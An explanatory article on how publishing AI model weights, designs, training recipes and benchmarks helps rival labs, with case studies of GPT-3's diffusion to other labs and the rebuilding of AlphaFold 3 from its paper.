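# How an open AI model release helps a rival lab: weights, designs, training methods, benchmarks and proof of possibility

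## What a release contains and how each part can help another lab

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all made such releases. Most people who download a model just want to use it, but some work at rival labs, which can gain in several ways at once. A rival gets a finished model to build on, a design to copy and sometimes a training method to follow. At the very least, it learns that such a model can be built. A good part of this help might have reached the rival without the weights, through a paper, a paid service or a public demonstration, but this is easy to overlook because everything usually comes out on the same day.

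### How labs make a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Engineers begin with the architecture, which sets how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. Most leading models are transformers, whose layers have an "attention" step that picks out the earlier words that matter most for the current one. Many are also mixtures of experts, in which a layer holds dozens or hundreds of parallel blocks (the experts) and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model grow very large without using all of it for every token. The weights are the billions of numbers that fill in the architecture.

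Pretraining sets the values of the weights. Engineers have the network predict each next token in text from the web, books and computer code. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

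Before the run, the engineers also choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights), how that rate changes during the run, and the batch size (how much text goes into each correction). Finding good values takes many smaller trial runs, and outsiders rarely hear about the failed runs.

Later training turns the base model into a product. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, targeted dataset, such as example answers to questions. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good outputs, such as answers that people preferred or that a program verified as correct. Developers have used these automated checks to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later training.

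The training recipe is the whole sequence of data, objectives, settings and engineering steps used to produce a model's weights. A lab can release the recipe or the weights without the other. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out what each component lets an outsider do. Trained weights plus the architecture let anyone run or fine-tune the model with very little computing power, because the training has already been done. Training code and data without the weights give an outsider the knowledge to train a model of the same kind, possibly just as good, but the outsider must supply the computing power for the whole run.

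### What a lab can publish, and what labs publish now

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels of access between secrecy and full disclosure:

- fully closed, where outsiders see a few chosen examples or nothing at all;
- gradual or staged release, where the lab opens the system up in steps;
- hosted access, through a website or app;
- access through an API, an interface that lets customers' own software send requests to the model;
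- downloadable, where the lab publishes the weights but keeps back other parts, such as the data;
- fully open, with data, code and documentation as well.

The scale mostly measures access to the model, and a technical paper has no fixed place on it. Solaiman therefore sorts the contents of a release separately, into three groups: the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it. The replication group includes the technical paper, the training code, settings such as batch size, and records such as the training loss. Solaiman notes that labs may withhold these for competitive reasons, and they can do so even when they release the weights. Some labs do the reverse, keeping the model closed but publishing how they built it. Even a closed service can reveal a little about its model, as when outsiders estimated the sizes of OpenAI's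 GPT-3 models by running an evaluation tool through the company's API.

"The weights" can mean several things. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, distinguishes the pretrained weights, the intermediate checkpoints saved during training, the fine-tuned weights, and the weights of the reward model that scores outputs during later training. A lab can publish any of these and keep the rest private. A rival that wants to do a lot of its own training will usually find the pretrained weights, or base model, a more useful starting point than the fine-tuned weights.

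In 2026 the usual frontier release is a downloadable model. Most frontier models that people call "open source" come without the training pipeline or the datasets, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Outsiders cannot repeat the training from start to finish, but they save computing power, money and time when they build on the released model.

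Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, measured the gap by checking the official documents of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and none met more than 10.

| What the developer documented | Open-weight entries, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Size of the pretraining data | 23 |
| Purpose of the data processing | 14 |
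| Methods of data processing | 10 |
| How it acquired the data | 5 |
| Mix of languages | 2 |
| Mix of subject domains | 0 |
| Training code | 0 |

The audit's criteria are strict, and a developer that gave its GPU-hours without enough detail on the method could score zero for them. The audit also leaves out later training, so a lab got no credit for explaining its reinforcement learning at length. Still, developers have not tended to disclose more with each release. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's fell from 6 to 3.

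Some releases are more complete, such as the Swiss one documented in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which includes weights, training and evaluation code, and a list that identifies every dataset. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, places Nvidia's Nemotron models between these fuller releases and more limited ones, because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of open-model downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

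Lambert reports that some developers release models under permissive licences, while others require a separate agreement from companies above a revenue threshold. Such terms bind a rival that builds its product on the files, but they restrict a rival much less if it only learns the model's layout from the files and trains its own network.

### What the files show

A typical download contains the weight files, a tokenizer (the list of tokens and the rules for splitting text into them) and a short configuration file. Software needs the configuration to build the network before loading the weights, so a lab cannot release usable weights without revealing the architecture.

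A hypothetical model's configuration file might list 48 layers, a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and 64 experts per layer, each 1,536 wide, with four used for each token. The weight files confirm most of this because they store the weights as tensors, which are named arrays of numbers with a definite shape. The token table has 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns, which shows the vocabulary size and the width. If each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 1,536, it holds about 18.9 million weights, and 64 experts in each of 48 layers hold 58 billion. Attention adds about 3.2 billion (four square matrices per layer), and the token tables for input and output add about 1 billion. The total is roughly 62 billion weights, of which only about 7.9 billion are used for each token. Some design choices don't affect the tensor shapes. For example, the shapes would be the same if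 the router picked eight experts instead of four, so a reader has to get that number from the configuration or the accompanying code.

Suppose the developer also states that it trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is the only fact about data that most developers give. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so the run took 6 × 7.9 billion × 10 trillion, or about 4.7 × 10²³ operations. From that, a rival can estimate what the run would cost on its own chips.

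Inspecting the weights does not reveal the mix of the data, the order in which the model saw it, the learning-rate schedule or the experiments that failed. Each final weight is the sum of a huge number of small corrections, and many different training histories could have led to it. Seger and colleagues list "tacit knowledge", meaning what only the researchers inside a lab know, as a separate component. They judge it often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced models.

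The weights do hold some trace of the data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover the mix of data used to fine-tune a model from its weights before and after fine-tuning. The method blends the two sets of weights in varying proportions to imitate the missing intermediate stages. At each stage, it measures how strongly sample texts of each category would have pushed the model in the direction it actually went. With BERT and GPT-2, both small and old, the estimated shares were off by 0.046 and 0.104 on average, while a guess of equal shares would have been off by 0.154. The method needs samples from the same source as the hidden data, which a rival may not have.

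*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) reports that released weights can guide the choice of substitute fine-tuning data from a large body of text, and that models trained on the substitute sometimes come close to the original. The method in *The Reference Matters* (2026) recovers only coarse attributes of the training data. These results fall far short of recovering a frontier model's pretraining mix, but they do show that released weights reveal a little about the training recipe.

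### Six channels

The idea that different disclosures have different effects is older than open-weight language models. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions" and considered each dimension separately. He argued that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, which tightens the race and makes it harder for a leader to pause for safety work. Openness about capabilities lets governments and the public see what is coming and prepare, without telling a competitor how to build it, though Bostrom cites a simple model in which even this makes the race worse. He was less concerned about open data, because many datasets serve only one application and, for general research, other datasets may do just as well. That judgement has not held up well for language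 models. Huang and colleagues describe the data mix as a primary determinant of what a model can do, and most frontier developers keep theirs secret.

Bostrom's dimensions do not include trained weights. They should be counted separately, because a lab that publishes its weights gives away what its computing power produced, and computing power is one of the two things he expected to stay unequal. With weights included, one lab can help another through six channels.

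1. Weights to build on. The rival fine-tunes the released model, or continues its pretraining on a large body of new text, and skips the cost of the original run.
2. Architecture and hyperparameters. The rival trains its own model from scratch, using a layout and settings that another lab has shown to work. It saves the search for them, which itself takes a lot of computing power.
3. Training recipe. The rival follows the published order of data, objectives and steps. This can lead to a reproduction, a model of its own that matches the published result.
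4. Evaluation targets. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once it is public, the rival's engineers have something definite to aim at and a score to beat.
5. Existence proof. This is public evidence that a capability can be reached, whether or not anyone explains the method. It makes the training run no cheaper, but it settles doubts about whether to pay for one. Bostrom points out that early knowledge of what has become feasible can be worth money in itself.
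6. The model as a teacher. In distillation, the rival trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that this works with closed models too, and that it cannot directly push the state of the art forward, since it needs a teacher that already exists. With open weights the rival can run the teacher itself, so no provider can limit its requests or close its account.

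### The removal test

The counterfactual gain from the weights through a given channel is the help a rival would have lost if the weights had stayed private and everything else had still been public. It excludes any help that the paper, the service or the demonstration would have delivered anyway. Bengio and colleagues describe the same comparison for dangers, which they call "marginal risk", and warn that it is hard to carry out in practice.

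Suppose a lab called Alder has built a model that fixes bugs in large programs. Its rival, Birch, has a similar budget but doubts that anyone can solve this problem yet.

In March Alder demonstrates the model in public, announces that it repairs 70% of the faults in a test set, and puts the test set online. Birch now has proof that such a model is possible and a benchmark to aim for. It can move people and chips to the problem and score its own models on the same faults, but it does not know how Alder achieved the result.

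In June, Alder publishes a paper describing the model's layout and the main idea behind its later training, which is to reward the model whenever a program it repaired passes its tests. Birch can copy both, but it still has to collect the programs, guess the settings that Alder left out, and pay for a full training run that may go wrong.

In September Alder releases the weights. Birch can have the model running within days, fine-tune it on its customers' code, and have it generate a million worked examples of code repairs to train a smaller model. It can also test the paper's claims directly and look up any detail of the layout that the paper skipped. Many people who download the files can do none of this. Solaiman (2025) argues in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that an available model may still be unusable for someone without the hardware or the tools. A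 rival lab already has both, so it gets more out of a download than almost anyone else.

Without the September release, Birch would still have the proof of possibility, the target, the design and the outline of the method, but not the finished model to build on. It could still have used Alder's model as a teacher, but only if Alder had sold access through an API. Had Alder done so in June, Birch could have bought many worked repairs, subject to Alder's price and terms of use.

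Suppose instead that Alder had never written the paper. The configuration file, which gave Birch almost no new information in September, would be its only source for the design. The test's result therefore applies only to one release in its circumstances, and the result for the same channel can differ in the next release.

How much a release helps a rival is also often a matter of time and money. With only the paper, Birch might have had a comparable model by the following spring, but it would have had to pay for its own training run. The cost of such a run tends to fall. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000.

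## GPT-3: a paper and a demonstration without weights

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and kept its weights private. Any help rival labs got therefore came from OpenAI's long paper about the model and from seeing what people did with it through a paid API, which opened within weeks.

### What OpenAI disclosed

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its weights for every token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the layout and main settings of eight models of different sizes, the largest of which was GPT-3. It also gave the data mix: 60% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22% pages that OpenAI had collected by following links, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia (the shares are rounded). Most developers of open-weight models now disclose less about their data.

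OpenAI withheld the training code and data as well as the weights. It identified its two book collections only as Books1 and Books2, and it did not explain the software that spread the training over many chips.

The main result was few-shot learning, in which a user puts some solved examples in the prompt and the model picks up the task with no change to its weights. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% this way, against 68.0% for the best earlier system. Other researchers had recently used the same test to argue against building ever larger models, because doubling a model's size had raised the score by only 1.5 points. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension.

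Brown and colleagues also measured how prediction error fell as they used more computation for training. The error followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation cut it by about the same proportion, and the trend held up to about 100 times the computation of earlier measurements. A lab that trusted this trend could estimate how much a larger training run would reduce error before paying for it.

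Many people had expected such a jump in size to bring diminishing returns, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on gwern.net. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, says participants found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data.

The paper got little public attention at first. OpenAI tried to avoid hype in how it wrote the paper and skipped the blog post that usually went with a major result. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Then, in July, early users of the API began posting demonstrations on Twitter, and the most popular ones showed GPT-3 writing working code. Searches peaked within about two weeks.

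### How other labs caught up

Ben Cottier traced what happened next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he researched mostly between April and August 2022 as a fellow at the think tank. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. He drew on published papers, a database he compiled from them, and interviews or emails with about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

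Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its weights for every token (which rules out mixtures of experts) and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Seven of the nine models qualified. The other two were PanGu-alpha, from a Chinese collaboration that included Huawei, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer collective EleutherAI. Both were clearly weaker than GPT-3.

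He distinguished four mechanisms by which a model, or the knowledge of how to make it, can spread:

- open publication, where the developer makes it public or lets someone else do so;
- replication, where another developer trains a model from scratch with the same architecture and comes within 2% of the original's benchmark scores;
- incremental research, where a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result;
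- multiple discovery, where two developers reach the same result independently.

Cottier included the last mainly as a check on the others. If a rival was about to reach the same result anyway, the publication did not help it much.

The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, which had 280 billion weights. DeepMind, then a separate lab under the same parent company as Google, finished training it seven months after the GPT-3 paper. By Cottier's original estimate, the first openly available model to match GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, published 23 months after the paper. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because DeepMind didn't disclose Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper.

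Most labs did incremental research instead of copying GPT-3. A wider survey by Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models from the two years before OPT-175B. None had widely available weights, and each developer had changed something, such as the size, the tokenizer or the main language. Meta, however, set out to copy GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta largely followed OpenAI's published design and settings, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable training run. The table compares the two models, with Cottier's cost estimates and, in brackets, his 90% intervals.

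| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 96 | 96 |
| Width of each layer | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00006 | 0.00012 |
| Tokens per batch | 3.2 million | 2 million |
| Computing cost of the final run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Computing cost including trials | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

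The $12 million is well above the minimum that Seger and colleagues cite for GPT-3, though the low end of Cottier's interval is close to that minimum. The fall in cost is more certain than either amount. In a later comment, Cottier attributed it mainly to better chips, because Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. Energy figures give a rough check on the fall. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on another open model of about this size, lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3 and 324 for OPT-175B, a fourfold drop.

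OpenAI's disclosures did not lead to the better chips. A training run of this size would still have cost far less for a lab that had read none of them and waited two years, so the sevenfold fall in cost can't count as help from GPT-3.

### Why Google and DeepMind followed

In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier named access to computing power as the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, followed by engineering expertise. Among the factors that sped up development, he ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first, sponsorship of computing power second, and free software for large-scale training third. This ranking was his judgement, based on interviews and the histories of a few projects, and he did not measure each factor's effect separately.

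Sponsorship and free software mattered mostly to smaller groups. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free use of its chips, for instance, and French public agencies paid for the computing behind BLOOM. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the means to collect the data. Cottier concluded that they had not been convinced that models like GPT-3 would be so useful or that the gains from scaling were so predictable. After GPT-3 convinced them, they built their own. He doubted that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to them.

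The direct evidence for this is a few recollections. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that Google clearly had the resources to build a model like GPT-3 earlier, but she could not say whether it would have been a priority. She also thought GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising.

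Cottier acknowledged that Turc's last remark counts somewhat against his ranking. It may still fit with the rest, because researchers can expect a larger model to work but fail to persuade their managers to pay for it, and a rival's success gives them a much better argument. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was a later existence proof of this kind.

### How many months the papers saved

When Cottier posted his study on the EA Forum, a discussion site, a reader said it would be more useful to know how much GPT-3's release had sped up other labs' projects than how long those labs took. Cottier replied that this was much harder to estimate. His best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 had sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on scaling by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. If that is right, without that knowledge DeepMind would have finished Gopher around June 2021 instead of December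 2020.

He used the same figure for the field as a whole. He thought that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper and its earlier paper on scaling laws, another lab would have made the same discoveries about six months later.

To reach six months, Cottier first asked when the field would have expected a model as large as GPT-3, and combined three answers. The average growth in training computation pointed to a date 25 months after GPT-3's actual one. Allowing for the fact that the most ambitious models often ran well above the average gave 2 months. A researcher at an AI safety lab guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

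0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then lowered the 11 months to six by intuition, because Turc had not been surprised and because the growth trends did not reflect the rising interest in language models since 2018. He also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans at the time.

The arithmetic is sensitive to some odd inputs. The 25 months is a weighted average of five trend lines, one of which gave an expected date of October 2026. Without that line, the total would be about nine months instead of 11.

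Nobody announced a GPT-3-like model until the South Korean company Naver did so a year after the paper. Cottier also took this as some evidence that no other lab had been close behind OpenAI, since such a lab would probably have published sooner. But DeepMind had Gopher for a full year before mentioning it in public, so a year without announcements is weak evidence about what labs were doing in private.

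Cottier also could not tell whether the speed-up came from insiders' knowledge, the paper or the excitement over the API. Any of these could have shown a rival that a model like GPT-3 was possible, but only the paper described the model's design and scaling curve in detail. We therefore can't work out from his estimate how many months a demonstration alone would have saved.

Readers also asked how much the 23-month delay depended on the choice of GPT-3. Developers had copied its predecessor GPT-2 faster, and small companies soon matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Cottier pointed to the cost of training. GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much computation as GPT-2, and OpenAI released no smaller versions of it. The image model Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's computation and used newer chips, making it perhaps 36 times cheaper to train. Because GPT-3 was very expensive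 for its time, the 23 months isn't good evidence of a typical delay.

### The diffusion cascade

Cottier's study also shows how a closed model can spread piece by piece, a process he called a diffusion cascade. At first, one lab has the model and no other lab has all the knowledge and resources needed to make a similar one. Other groups then publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods. Each publication supplies part of what was missing, and eventually someone has enough to build a similar model.

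For OPT-175B, for example, Meta's engineers took the layout and many of the settings from the GPT-3 paper. They used GPT-2's tokenizer and split the training across chips with Nvidia's free Megatron-LM software. Part of their training text came from the Pile, a collection that EleutherAI had assembled and published. OpenAI could withhold its own code, but it had no control over Nvidia, which has good reason to make training easier on the chips it sells.

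In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier estimated that publishing all the hyperparameters of a GPT-3-like model saves someone who copies it 8% of the total computing cost (90% interval 1% to 20%). EleutherAI used GPT-3's settings as a guide instead of searching for its own, and he put the time this saved at two weeks in one part of the study and a month in another. He thought the lack of open training code had delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers and experience.

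These numbers are also rough guesses, as estimates of the same saving range from two weeks to a month. The difference between EleutherAI and Meta is easier to believe, because published code is most useful to groups that would struggle to write their own, so it helps the leading labs least.

EleutherAI had the published settings, its own dataset and free use of CoreWeave's chips, but still stopped at 20 billion weights. Its lead contributor thought that with enough chips the team would have had a 40–50% chance of matching GPT-3, an estimate Cottier considered overconfident.

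### What OPT-175B's weights and logbook added

Meta released its OPT models in May 2022. Anyone could download the smaller ones, which had up to 66 billion weights. Meta gave the 175-billion-weight model to researchers on request, including those at industry labs, under a non-commercial licence. It also published its training code and a logbook of the training run.

OPT-175B was a weaker match for GPT-3 than Cottier first thought. It scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, right at his threshold for a replication. Zhang and colleagues found that it lagged GPT-3 when the prompt included solved examples, the ability OpenAI had advertised. It also handled direct instructions badly and tended to get stuck repeating itself. After readers raised the problem, Cottier conceded that he probably would not have classed it as a successful replication if he had started the project later.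 On that stricter view, an open model equal to GPT-3 took more than 23 months to appear.

The leading labs gained very little from the OPT-175B weights. By May 2022 Google and DeepMind had better models of their own and little to learn from a two-year-old design. Researchers without millions of dollars for a training run gained much more. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of them could get access to OPT-175B, far more than the number of people who had ever worked on building such a model.

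Some of those researchers could already use GPT-3 through the API, so the weights mainly saved them money and freed them from the provider's limits on how much text the model could produce and how they could fine-tune it. Cottier estimated that generating 150 million English words would cost about $240 with one's own copy of BLOOM, which anyone could download from the summer of 2022, and $4,000 through OpenAI's API. Running the copy also took a skilled person, who would perhaps need a few months to learn how.

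The logbook recorded things that papers usually leave out. Over two months of training on 992 chips, hardware failures forced Meta to restart manually at least 35 times and swap out more than 100 machines. The training loss, which measures prediction error, sometimes rose sharply instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. They also tried a simpler optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), but progress soon stalled and they switched back. They estimated that the whole project, including trials and downtime, had roughly twice the footprint of the final run.

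Outsiders could not have recovered this tacit knowledge from the weights. A lab planning its first large training run would have learned just as much about what goes wrong if Meta had published the logbook and kept the model private.

### How publication has changed since

In all nine of Cottier's cases, the developers published details of the training process, architecture and hyperparameters. He expected the leading labs to become more closed, and they did. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size, training data and training method.

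In 2020, a rival lab could read much about how GPT-3 was built but could not download the model. A typical open-weight release in 2026 includes the model but much less information about how it was built. In 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, with a detailed paper but no weights, as with GPT-3.

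## AlphaFold 3: rebuilding a model from its paper

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shape that biological molecules take when they bind to each other. A user enters the sequence of a protein, DNA or RNA strand, plus a text description of any smaller molecule such as a drug, and the model returns a position for every atom. AlphaFold 2 handled only proteins. Drug companies care most about the small molecules, because a drug usually works by fitting into a pocket on a protein.

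*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with two main parts. The first, called the trunk, builds a table with an entry for every pair of units in the complex (amino acids, DNA or RNA bases, or single atoms of other molecules). It draws on an alignment of related sequences from other species, since amino acids that change together in evolution are often close together in space. The second part uses diffusion, starting from random atom positions and removing the noise step by step, guided by the table. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs trained this part by adding noise to known structures and having the network recover the true positions.

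### What Google DeepMind released, and when

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024. Its supplement contained pseudocode (a step-by-step description of an algorithm, not runnable code), the input features and the training settings. DeepMind kept the code and weights private and offered a free web server for non-commercial use.

Structural biologists objected within days. In the open letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight other scientists complained that the server allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules. One of the ten had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The scientists warned that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months.

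The server was no use for producing a rival model's training data either. At ten predictions a day, a user with one account would have collected about 1,100 structures by the end of August, while developers in this field train on hundreds of thousands or millions of predicted structures.

In November 2024, Abramson and colleagues announced in an *Addendum* (2024) that DeepMind had released the inference code, which runs a trained model but does not train one. The weights were more restricted. The notes accompanying the code, Google's *AlphaFold 3*, permit people to use the weights only if they received them directly from Google, under terms that exclude commercial use, so a rival company still could not build on them.

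### Models built without the weights

Baidu's PaddleHelix team was first, posting *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2024) on 30 August, less than four months after the *Nature* paper. In its project notes, *Biomolecular Structure Prediction with HelixFold3*, the team credits the AlphaFold 3 paper and its own earlier models. Baidu reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's on common small molecules, nucleic acids and proteins, and released HelixFold3 for academic research.

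Ten days later the startup Chai Discovery published its own model, Chai-1. *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) described it as the result of "a few months of intense work". On PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with a bound small molecule, Chai-1 placed the molecule within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position 77% of the time, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. The difference is about four structures, so this is a tie. The preprint, *Chai-1* (2024), offered the weights for non-commercial use, along with a web service that drug companies could use for free. Chai Discovery now licenses the weights and code under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use.

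Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came out in November, just after DeepMind's code, but it was built from the paper alone. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues report in *Boltz-1* that they had asked for the AlphaFold 3 weights but had not received them. They first reproduced the model from the supplement, then changed parts of it. They trained Boltz-1 for 68,000 steps of 128 examples, about 8.7 million examples in all. AlphaFold 3 trained for nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples, about 38 million in all, and took roughly four times as much computing time. The biotech company Genesis Therapeutics and the US Department of Energy supplied much of the computing power for Boltz-1.

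Without the weights, Wohlwend and colleagues could not run AlphaFold 3 on the structures they used to test Boltz-1. They compared Boltz-1 with Chai-1 instead and found the two about equal on 520 recent structures and on 72 from CASP15, a structure-prediction contest. The claim that Boltz-1 reached AlphaFold 3's level therefore depended on Chai-1 having reached it too. Boltz-1 also sometimes placed whole chains on top of each other, a mistake AlphaFold 3 occasionally makes. They suspected that Boltz-1 did this partly because they could train it only on small sections of each complex.

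The team published everything, including the training code and data, under the permissive MIT licence. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, the team did so because AlphaFold 3 was limited to academic research. DeepMind's restrictions thus created some of the demand for copies, and fewer groups might have retrained the model if companies could have used the original.

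### Apparent errors in the pseudocode

The supplement was detailed, but parts of it looked wrong to people who tried to implement the model. Ligo Biosciences, a startup, wrote its own version and first trained it on single proteins. Its *AlphaFold3 Open-Source Implementation* lists three problems with the supplement.

The first concerned the order of operations in the module that processes the related sequences. Each block of this module updates its representation of the sequences and passes information to the table of pairs, the only output that later parts of the network use. The pseudocode put the passing step first, so the last block's update to the sequences had no effect on the prediction. Ligo swapped the two steps, which matched the order in AlphaFold 2.

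The second was a formula for how much each training example should count, depending on how much noise the engineers had added to it. With t for the amount of noise and σ for a constant (16 in this model), the two versions were:

- in the supplement: (t² + σ²) / (t + σ)²
- in the 2022 paper by Karras and colleagues that DeepMind cited for its diffusion method: (t² + σ²) / (t × σ)²

The supplement's formula differs from the Karras formula only in having a plus sign where there should be a multiplication sign. The Karras formula simplifies to 1/t² + 1/σ², which falls as the noise level t increases. An example with t = 1 gets a weight of about 1.0, and one with t = 160 gets about 0.004. Under the supplement's formula the weights are 0.89 and 0.83, so very noisy examples count almost as much as nearly clean ones. Ligo found that this version also made the training loss 100 to 1,000 times larger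 at the start, and concluded that the plus sign was a typing error.

The third was a missing residual connection, the standard practice of adding a layer's output to its input. In short training runs, Ligo found that the network learned much faster with the connection than without it. Ligo was least sure about this one, because DeepMind might have left the connection out on purpose.

The Boltz-1 team, Wohlwend and colleagues, made the same three changes. They noted that some of their differences from AlphaFold 3 might only correct reporting mistakes in its paper. They also worried that the network could predict the right shape in the wrong orientation, which might spoil the next round of noise removal. They added a rotation to correct the orientation, but it made little difference to the final model.

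The rebuilders found these problems by comparing the supplement with the papers it cited and with AlphaFold 2's public code, and by training small models. After November, they could check the order of operations and the residual connection in DeepMind's inference code, but not the weighting formula, which is used only in training.

Rebuilders also introduced their own errors. Ligo warned that training often "fails silently", meaning that a network with a bug still learns, but slightly less well. The OpenFold3 project, led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University, found several bugs in the first version of its copy after releasing it. For example, the code that handles known structures of similar proteins multiplied chain numbers together instead of checking whether they were equal.

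### Protenix, Boltz-2 and OpenFold3

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published its first report on *Protenix* in January 2025, after the AlphaFold 3 weights had become available to academics. ByteDance trained Protenix from scratch and called it a comprehensive reproduction of AlphaFold 3. Its project page for *Protenix* lists later versions, including Protenix-v1 from February 2026, which has 368 million weights. A larger version with 464 million followed in April.

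Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds, which AlphaFold 3 does not. Its developers trained it on more recent structures.

OpenFold3 took longer. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* said a fully open OpenFold3 was expected by the end of 2024, but it launched on 28 October 2025, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. OpenFold aims to match AlphaFold 3 as exactly as possible and also publishes its training data, so outsiders can repeat the whole process.

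| Model | Developer | First report or launch | Current terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | academic research |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | MIT licence |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenFold3 | Columbia University and partners | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

### How close the copies came

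ByteDance says Protenix-v1 outperforms AlphaFold 3 on a range of benchmarks while using a model of the same size, training structures from the same period and the same amount of computation per prediction. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report*, published later in 2026, partly contradicts this. It compared AlphaFold 3 with five of the newer models and concluded that none had fully matched it on every type of molecule.

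AlphaFold 3 was still the best overall at placing small molecules. On FoldBench, a benchmark from another group, the new OpenFold3 and Protenix-v1 performed about as well as AlphaFold 3, and most of the differences were within statistical error. The clearest gap was in predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. These models start from random numbers, so users can run one many times and keep the prediction with the highest confidence score. With up to 1,000 runs per complex, AlphaFold 3 improved more from the extra runs than either Protenix-v1 or OpenFold3.

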